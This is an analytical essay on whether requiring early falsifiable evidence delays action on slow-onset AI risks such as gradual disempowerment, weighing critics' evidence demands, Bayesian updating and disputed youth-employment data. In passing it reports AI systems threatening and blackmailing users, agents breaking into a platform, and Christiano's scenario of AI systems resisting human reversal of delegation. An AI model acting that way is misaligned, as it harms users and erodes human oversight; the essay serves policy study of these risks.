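# Does Demanding Early Falsifiable Evidence Bias Decisions Against Acting on Slow-Onset Risks?

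## What is the argument against waiting for proof?

A slow-onset risk is a possible harm that builds up over years in steps that each look minor. Greenhouse gas emissions are a familiar example, since no single tonne matters much but the total can permanently alter the climate. Governments usually want evidence before they restrict something, and the evidence for a slow harm tends to grow only as fast as the harm does. If clear proof comes only when nobody can stop the harm, waiting for proof amounts to deciding never to act. In debates about artificial intelligence, this argument applies mainly to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover.

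In numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. Decisive evidence of the harm arrives at some time, E.
2. The intervention window closes at some time, W.
3. E is later than W.
4. The evidential standard forbids action before decisive evidence, that is, before E.
5. So the standard forbids action for ever, or at least for as long as action could work.

Decisive evidence is evidence strong enough to convince nearly all informed people, including sceptics. The intervention window is the period before the point of no return, when action could still prevent or reverse the harm. An evidential standard is how strong the evidence must be before a rule allows action.

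The conclusion does follow. Action can help only before W, and W comes before E, so a standard that forbids action before E forbids all action that could help. It permits action only once it is too late. To use invented dates, if the window closes in 2040 and decisive evidence arrives in 2045, the rule permits action five years too late. If the dates are swapped, the same rule leaves five years to act, less the time it takes to pass and enforce a law. The order of the dates therefore determines whether a strict standard is harmless or fatal.

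Premises 1 to 3 are factual. The first two mainly name dates, though either could be false. There is no W if people can reverse the harm at any time. If the evidence never becomes decisive, there is no E, and the rule never permits action. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is a prediction about one particular harm and can be true of some slow-onset risks but not others. Premise 4 is a claim about what we ought to do. Whether any actual critic holds such a rule is a separate question, and many may ask for much less than decisive evidence.

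Line 5 is not yet a recommendation either. It supports dropping the standard only if losing every chance to stop the harm would be worse than the consequences of acting on weaker evidence. That depends on how likely the harm is, which the five lines don't address. Someone could accept all five and still wait because they think the harm is improbable or the remedy ruinous.

Premise 3 gets some support from banking, an example that Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives in a commentary on AI risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Overstretched banks could borrow from others, so the failures that might have prompted stricter rules did not do so until reserves fell past a tipping point and a shock could bring down the system. The case supports the claim that evidence can come late, but it is weaker support for the claim that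 it comes *too* late, because central banks did act after the financial crisis and now run stress tests to find such weaknesses. For a future harm, nobody can check directly whether decisive evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. A sceptic who also demands decisive evidence for premise 3 will probably never have to accept it in time, which may show either that the sceptic is consistent or that waiting for proof is a problem.

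### Falsifiability and bias

Falsifiable evidence is different from proof, though people often ask for them interchangeably. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Suppose an economist predicts that wages will fall below half of national income by 2035. Her claim is falsifiable today, long before anyone knows whether it is true, and even if it came true, it would not settle whether humanity was losing control of its future. Asking for falsifiable claims is compatible with the argument above, which applies only when someone also demands that action wait until the forecasts have come true and the sceptics have conceded.

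Every standard favours some outcome, so a standard can be called biased only relative to a stated benchmark. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which lets some guilty people go free, and a sensitive smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast. Both standards are deliberate, because the people who chose them thought one error was worse than the other. Here, a rule is *biased against acting* if it tends to produce inaction more often than the probabilities and costs justify.

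Suppose a harm would cost 100 and a measure certain to prevent it would cost 10. To minimize expected costs, the measure should be taken if the harm is more than 10% likely. A rule that requires 95% certainty blocks it at every probability between 10% and 95%, so by that benchmark the rule is badly biased. If the measure costs 95 instead, the bias disappears. It may also disappear under a different benchmark, such as the principle that a state may restrict people's business only on proof of injury to others. If the harm is only 1% likely, doing nothing is right even when the measure costs 10, although a rule that could never have given any other answer is right only by luck.

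### The main case: gradual disempowerment

The argument usually starts from *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that machine learning will make it much easier to pursue goals that we can measure quickly, but will help far less with goals that we can't. Institutions rely on measurable proxies for what people want. A police force, for example, tries to reduce complaints and increase the public's reported sense of security. For some time this leads to better policing, but much stronger optimisation leads the force to hide failures and suppress complaints. Christiano thought people could notice this and fix the targets for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for human reasoning to repair.

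Christiano doubted that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and the forces taking control away from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In the terms of the argument, E may never come. He was more explicit about W in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he said that once people have delegated enough work to AI systems, they can no longer reverse the change, because by then nearly everyone doing anything in the world is an AI system that does not want them to. Christiano did not claim that his ideas were new, and Nick Bostrom had already listed the slow erosion of human values among existential risks in 2002. The second half of Christiano's essay describes a different, sudden breakdown, in which AI systems that seek influence fail together.

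In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes "decisive" risks, which are abrupt catastrophes such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her thought experiment is set in 2040, when fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has spread through democracies and autocracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and nations are too distrustful and too busy with their own crises to respond together.

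Kasirzadeh assigns no probability to the story. If something like it happened, the blackout would be both the proof and the point of no return, so E and W would almost coincide. But she also considers the objection that nobody could track such a complex process. She replies that it calls for monitoring thresholds and early warning signals, and admits that this monitoring would take a lot of development. If it worked and sceptics trusted it, E would come earlier and premise 3 might turn out false.

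The fullest version of the gradual scenario needs no triggering event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) seek to explain why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. They think it is partly because people control these systems deliberately, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems have never been able to run without people. Without that dependence, there would be much less to keep them serving human interests.

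For over a century, around 60% of American output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI systems do most of the work, most income will no longer go to workers, and they will lose much of their influence as buyers over what the economy produces. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions to AI.

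States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need has forced even autocrats to give something in return. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI profits to oil-rich "rentier" states, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Automated police and armies would also replace the people who might refuse an order. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas spread through people, and ideas that ruined whole communities tended to disappear with those communities. Once AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if they ruin the communities that adopt them.

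If a healthy state responds to a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income, the problem moves from the economy into politics, because citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. This is also a large part of why correction might fail, since people would be relying on votes, strikes and purchases that had already lost much of their force.

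Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but steadily lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment matters most to the argument against waiting for proof, because growth would be strong and public services might improve, so the usual indicators would give no cause for alarm.

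All this is reasoning from incentives and historical comparison. The paper contains no measurement showing that the process has begun, and Kulveit and colleagues published the conference version as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. They don't date E or W, but they believe people can still intervene, which would mean W is still in the future. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes the problem in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* as potentially very important but is very uncertain how likely it is. One counter-argument in the profile is that advanced AI, if it avoids the other dangers, may help people solve this one.

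A hypothetical case shows how the beginning of a slow-onset harm might look to the people living through it. An advertising agency that used to hire four junior copywriters every autumn hires only one this year, because its senior staff now draft with AI. Profits are up and the clients are content. A graduate who has sent out sixty applications hears from her parents that the economy is slow and reads in the newspaper that universities teach the wrong things. Both explanations are reasonable. There is some evidence for the pattern in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, where Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing.

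If their hypothesis is true, Kulveit and colleagues write, firms and individuals could next stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which would make the machines harder to do without. 80,000 Hours adds that the first adopters' success encourages their rivals to copy them. Even if the hypothesis were false, the agency would still hire one copywriter instead of four, and the graduate's year would look the same.

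### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report*, part of an effort that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, had more than 100 expert contributors, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed, while acting too early risks introducing useless or even harmful measures.

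Bengio and colleagues' point about waiting for conclusive evidence is close to premise 4, but their claim about its consequences is milder than line 5. They hold that waiting is dangerous, but do not claim that it permanently rules out effective action. They write that evidence about AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities is already robust, whereas evidence about risks from future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The dilemma they describe is not wholly independent support for the main case, because their writing group included Kasirzadeh, as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

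The five-step argument leaves out the downsides of acting early. Bengio and colleagues warn in their summary that premature action can entrench ineffective measures, so a mistaken rule may itself become hard to undo. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when its effects are least known, except that here the rules may also become harder to change over time. Anyone who gives up premise 4 still needs some weaker standard to replace it. The weaker the standard, the more measures it will allow against harms that would never have happened. This is the usual objection to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require action against serious harm before anyone has proved it.

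## What evidence do critics ask for, and why?

Critics of AI regulation ask for evidence, though they rarely say it must be decisive, and they can mean at least four different things by it. Suppose someone claims that AI is eroding citizens' influence over their government. One critic wants a theory that makes testable predictions about present systems, and asks what we should expect to see next year if the claim is true. Another wants an observed harm, and asks who has lost anything. A third wants a measurement of the marginal risk over existing technology, and asks how much of the loss comes from AI rather than from lobbying or television. A fourth wants a calibrated probability, and asks how likely the whole story is and why anyone should trust the number. Each demand has its own justification, and some can be met much earlier than others.

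### Testable predictions

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, demand a theory we can test on existing AI systems. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and write that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the debate. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current training methods to produce AI systems with preferences alien to ours, and they expect those systems to kill everyone once they are powerful enough. This hypothesis differs from gradual disempowerment, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu do not discuss.

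The critics argue that if a theory describes what current training methods do to an AI system's motives, it should also predict something about the systems those methods have already produced. Otherwise, they argue, it is unfalsifiable in practice. They do not ask to see a hostile superintelligence, which they say "would be unreasonable". Their best reason for asking for evidence is that hidden motives can explain anything. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence.

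Barnett and colleagues' charge of unfalsifiability seems inconsistent with the rest of their essay. Yudkowsky and Soares offered evidence from existing systems, including blackmail by an AI model and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and looks human rather than alien. They add that the theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever see. But if present behaviour counts against the theory, then the theory does make predictions about present systems, and their objection is really that those predictions failed. One reader replied online that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, which could be true but also makes the theory harder to check.

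Barnett and colleagues' argument about iteration bears more directly on timing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity gets one try, because engineers can test their ideas only on systems too weak to overpower us. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between those systems and ones that could. They point out that Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range. During that period people can observe and correct problems, as they did with cars and planes, and as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. In the terms of the argument against waiting, they expect that enough evidence to act on will arrive before W.

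Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can accept that the transition will be slow and still doubt that problems will be corrected along the way. Patching works when somebody recognizes a fault and has the motive and power to fix it. A company soon fixes a chatbot that insults its customers, but at the advertising agency that stopped hiring juniors, profits are up and clients are content, so nobody reports a problem. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose influence over the course of the transition through votes, strikes and purchases, which they would otherwise use to demand a fix. They may be wrong about that, but OpenAI's success with its chatbots is weak evidence against them, because OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to succeed.

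The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts that workers' share of income will fall as AI does more of the work, and that governments that depend on revenue from AI companies will become less responsive to voters. If AI took over much of the work and neither happened, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. So far, its defenders have mostly not said when these changes should appear or how large they should be, so they can always answer that it is too early to tell.

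### Observed harm

Some critics ask for evidence of the harm itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, who said much the same about AI discrimination.

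The Lofgren letter concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell count his veto among the objections to acting on harms that nobody has observed. This is only partly fair, because Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, insisted on "empirical evidence and science" but also agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Much of his complaint was that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power needed to develop them, so it would have covered even basic uses of large models and missed smaller ones that might be as dangerous.

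Governor Newsom, who vetoed a California AI bill in 2024, wanted an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, which can be done before anyone has been harmed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any implication that it lacked an empirical basis in a statement on the California Senate District 11 website. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), the governor turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for the analysis. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), concluded that carefully designed policy can itself speed up scientific understanding, which does not amount to telling legislators to wait.

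Critics have good reasons to ask for evidence of harm before a new technology is restricted. Many predicted harms never occur, and restrictions fall on people who have done nothing wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and online banking and commerce came to depend on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for it when the harm is only anticipated, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists. Regulators can also learn from an actual accident which fault to fix, whereas a rule written beforehand may address the wrong one.

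A writer for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out in 2024 that the ideal amount of real-world evidence of a catastrophe is none. With slow-onset risks, people can also live with the harm for years without recognising it. The graduate with sixty failed applications has observed something, but whether it counts as an observed harm *from AI* depends on who has to be convinced.

### Marginal risk

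Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that the United States should depart from its existing rules for computer systems only "once we understand the marginal risks". These are the risks that AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. One reason for this test is that restricting a chatbot protects nobody if a search engine already returns the same instructions for making a poison. Computer worms, by contrast, were a new threat that came with the internet and called for new policy.

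Casado also cites past warnings that did not come true. Many people thought OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet by 2024 far stronger models had been in use for years with, he says, minimal effects on the threat landscape. He saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing that year's presidential election. But he also calls AI "tremendously safe", which his own test doesn't support, because if the marginal risk is still a matter of "research questions and hypotheticals", as he says, nobody has measured it to be low.

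Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, also recommended studying marginal risk, but they tied the standard of proof to the size of the intervention, asking for a "high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want "highly committal policy". The seventeen academics didn't say how high the standard should be or which policies were highly committal. They wanted early warning systems as soon as possible. Their statement appeared five days before Newsom's veto.

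By the summer of 2025, all seventeen, now with three more co-authors, had dropped the explicit call for a high standard, though they still recommended a focus on marginal risk. They said that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is thin and should use policy to produce more of it. They acknowledged that people had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. They also noted that evidence in health policy usually means trials or observational data, whereas economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. The case for gradual disempowerment already includes some evidence by the norms of economics, though not much, and almost none by those of medicine.

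Measuring marginal risk works best when a single model could harm a victim in one identifiable way. When a risk builds slowly, each step measured separately adds only a small amount. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 companies hand work to AI and each lowers workers' share of national income by 0.03 percentage points. A regulator who examines any one company finds nothing worth regulating, yet together the companies have lowered the share from 60% to 30%. To measure the total effect, she would have to compare the country with a version of itself in which AI had not taken over the work. Nobody can observe that version, so she could only estimate the effect, for example by comparing industries that automated early with industries that did not.

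### Calibrated probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can show that forecasts of human extinction from AI are calibrated. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no set of similar cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory, which leaves only the forecaster's judgement.

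Those judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

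A good record on ordinary questions does not show whose estimates of rare dangers are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability, and so does G, except that she never goes below 1%. She would therefore rate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousand times too high. This affects only about one question in a hundred and worsens her score on those questions very little, so chance variation in the scores hides it. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% likely to outscore her. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, he would need about a trillion.

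Narayanan and Kapoor care about this mainly for a political reason. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and an unexplained number gives those people no reasoning to examine. This is a principle about when the state owes people a justification, and someone who gives safety more weight against liberty could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting. A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replied that stated probabilities at least let people track who has been right.

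Narayanan and Kapoor support some action without a calibrated probability of existential risk. They concede at the start that concrete evidence of such a risk may come too late, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also see a use for forecasts of economic effects such as changes in the labour market, where forecasters can build up a meaningful record. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they give no probabilities for their own view of AI but try to make predictions that would show whether it is wrong. The early stages of gradual disempowerment are mostly changes in employment, income and politics, so forecasters could make testable predictions about them too.

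### Is the evidence itself skewed?

All four demands depend on what researchers have managed to find out, and Casper and colleagues argue that this evidence is skewed towards reassuring findings. Their first reason is that companies disclose selectively. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the system but never published a report on the choices that had led to the behaviour because, they argue, doing so was not in its public relations interest.

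Regulators have since gained some power to ask for evidence. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns of serious gaps in the duty to report incidents. The warning came after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and after two incidents in May and June that became known only later. These cases also make Casado's 2024 remark about minimal effects seem out of date.

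A bigger problem for gradual disempowerment is that some effects are hard to measure. Casper and colleagues give the example of bias in language models, where developers can easily detect and suppress openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler associations persist. A loss of influence over institutions is harder still to measure, and would go unmeasured even if every company were honest.

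A lack of warnings is weaker evidence of safety when monitors are unlikely to detect the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a harm has a 50% chance of existing and that the people monitoring for it never raise false alarms. If they would detect a real harm 90% of the time, hearing no warning from them lowers its probability from 50% to about 9%. If they would detect it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%.

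Relying on precedent can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think that those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. *Challenger* failed suddenly, but a long run of good results could be just as misleading about a slow failure.

Their last source of skew is money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2024 statement on evidence-based policy did not disclose the commercial affiliations of five of its seventeen signatories, though the group did list such ties in 2025. Casper and colleagues see a resemblance to the tobacco industry's use of scientific doubt to delay regulation. Casado told an audience that, as a venture capitalist, he clearly had a bias and should not be driving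 the conversation (Fortune, 2024).

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this using 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies' comments contained fewer citations than other people's, once the researchers allowed for length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers would have expected more citations from companies if companies were flooding regulators with favourable research. They found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* let industry control the information that regulators receive. But Casper and colleagues are mainly worried about how industry influences which research gets done, which the study doesn't measure. For example, a company that cites very little could still have paid for the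 studies that a university cites.

People who want action select evidence too. Tran and colleagues found that every type of commenter cited its own work. They also report an earlier finding that congressional committees and think tanks on opposite sides of American politics rarely cite the same research. Only 5% of the papers cited by either side were cited by both. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk run high because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and because giving a high estimate of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show that they belong. Yudkowsky and Soares's list of alarming incidents leaves out the millions of conversations in which nothing went wrong. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom's demand for evidence but omit his refusal to wait for a catastrophe. Their historical examples of delay (tobacco,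 acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change) are all cases in which the warnings turned out to be right.

We can't assume that the selection biases on the two sides cancel out, because nobody knows how strong each one is. It is sensible to discount what interested parties choose to publish, whichever side they are on. Gradual disempowerment would still be hard to measure, whatever anyone's motives. This difficulty weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment can't be happening because nobody has found it, but it isn't evidence that it is happening.

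### What the timing premise defeats

If premise 3 is true, decisive evidence of gradual disempowerment will arrive only after the window for action has closed, so nobody can reasonably insist on observing disempowerment itself first. But some critics would accept evidence of a smaller harm, such as a lasting fall in young people's employment that economists can trace to AI. That evidence may arrive years before the window closes, and the argument gives no reason to reject a request for it.

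A demand to measure AI's total marginal effect on human influence cannot be met early, because most of that effect would have to happen before anyone could measure it. Researchers can study narrower effects now. For example, they could compare cities that let AI decide welfare claims with cities that don't, and see whether residents find it harder to get a decision reversed where AI decides. Asking for such studies is reasonable, as long as nobody treats a small effect in each one as proof that the total effect is small.

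A strict demand for calibration fails whether or not premise 3 is true. The permanent disempowerment of humanity could happen only once, so no forecaster will ever have a record of predicting it, and a rule that requires such a record would never permit action. Forecasters would also have no record of predicting an invented danger, so rejecting the rule is no reason to believe in this one. The objection doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor's actual position, which is that a policy needs stronger justification when it would restrict people's freedom. The timing of the evidence doesn't make such a policy any less restrictive.

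The demand for testable predictions is almost entirely reasonable. Defenders of gradual disempowerment can say today what they expect to happen to wages, tax revenue and governments' responsiveness, and what would change their minds. Barnett and colleagues also require evidence that supports the underlying theory, so some of the predictions would have to come true first. If the window for acting closes in 2040, a government can wait to check a forecast about 2029 but not one about 2045.

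## What can early signs show if they look like ordinary social problems?

A successful forecast supports a hypothesis only if the predicted event would have been less likely if the hypothesis were false. Suppose defenders of gradual disempowerment predict that fewer young people will find office jobs by 2029, and they are right. The same fall could happen under *ordinary disruption*, in which AI changes work much as computers did and people change jobs but keep their influence over the economy and the state. If the fall is equally likely under both hypotheses, the successful forecast is no reason to prefer either.

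### How much is a sign worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when we write it in terms of odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradual disempowerment starts with a probability of 10% and ordinary disruption with 90%, so the odds are 1 to 9. If the fall in office jobs is 60% likely under gradual disempowerment and 30% likely under ordinary disruption, the ratio is 2. Seeing the fall then doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If the fall is 60% likely under both, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%, however confidently anyone predicted the fall.

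Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 8, which raises a probability of 10% to 47%. But signs are independent only if, under each hypothesis, seeing one doesn't change how likely the others are. Social problems rarely meet that condition. If young people can't find office jobs, more of them will live with their parents and they will pay less income tax, whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who already knows about the jobs learns almost nothing from the other two facts, so the probability may still be only about 18%, rather than the 47% that three independent signs would give.

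Sceptics can't conclude much from the lack of distinctive evidence either. Suppose gradual disempowerment has only a 5% chance of producing, this early, evidence that ordinary disruption could never produce. Not seeing such evidence then lowers the probability of gradual disempowerment from 10% to about 9.5%.

If seeing a sign would raise the probability, failing to see it must lower it. In the example with chances of 60% and 30%, finding that office jobs had held up would lower the probability from 10% to 6%. Someone who treats a fall in jobs as displacement, and a rise in jobs as prosperity hiding the problem, can't count either as evidence. Kulveit and colleagues come close to this problem on living standards, because people prosper under relative disempowerment and struggle under absolute disempowerment. Their hypothesis is easier to test on income and spending, because both versions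 predict that people will earn a smaller share of income and have less say in how it is spent.

Bayes' rule doesn't specify the starting probability. A reader who starts at 1% and sees the same three independent signs should end at about 7%, so two people with different starting probabilities can agree on how strong each sign is as evidence and still disagree about how likely the danger is.

### The gap in young people's employment

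A current dispute about young American workers shows how hard it is to find a sign with a ratio far from 1. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, compared with 15% lower in July 2025.

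Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Exposed young workers were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs, so the gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say these descriptive facts do not establish how much of the gap AI caused.

Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so the decline since then is more than the end of that boom. Differences in education are harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but it shrank to 9 once they allowed for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling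 during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Or AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. A national survey also shows a gap of about 2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll records, although the two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that remote work explains more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners from a distance, so a firm that goes remote may prefer people who already know the job. But remote work and AI affect largely the same occupations. When Lambert and Schindler ranked occupations by exposure to each, the correlation between the rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. At the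 advertising agency that stopped hiring juniors, the senior staff who draft with AI may also work from home most of the week, and the manager may not know which change made her want fewer beginners.

Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, compared with occupations with low exposure. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors. Their results cover only the balance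 between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, so they don't claim to have ruled out large effects of AI.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Fortune (2026) reported on Federal Reserve research which found that the gap between young and older workers' unemployment widened only briefly in 2020 in jobs that require physical presence, but has not returned to normal in jobs that people can do remotely. The researchers estimated that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). These findings are not fully independent of Lambert and Schindler's, because they all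 compare occupations that suit remote work with occupations that don't. Some other difference between those occupations could bias all the results.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their own data. They used a measure of remote work supplied by Lambert and Schindler, and the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. They then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement may therefore come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and identified juniors largely by their role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and identified juniors by age.

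Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households, to study unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. When they also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, the graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026. Across occupations, they found some link between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

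Fairlie and Wu's result contradicts the payroll figures less directly than it might seem to. A graduate who wanted to write advertisements and now works in a hotel doesn't add to their unemployment rate, but she is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth in less exposed jobs had offset most of the losses, leaving total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds only about 2% lower. A survey can also miss a real effect if it includes too few people from each group. Still, Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against the idea that AI has already put large numbers of graduates out of work.

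### What would separate AI from remote work?

Jobs that AI and remote work affect differently are the most useful for telling which is the main cause of weaker employment among young people. AI can do part of the work of bank tellers and receptionists, who can't easily work from home, while family therapists and lawyers can work remotely and are less exposed to AI. Young people's employment should weaken most in the first group if AI is the main cause, and in the second if remote work is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI exposure went with slower employment growth for young workers both in jobs they can do remotely and in jobs they can't. This favours AI as the explanation, but few occupations combine high exposure to one with low exposure to the other, so the evidence is weaker than a reader might expect from the size of the payroll sample.

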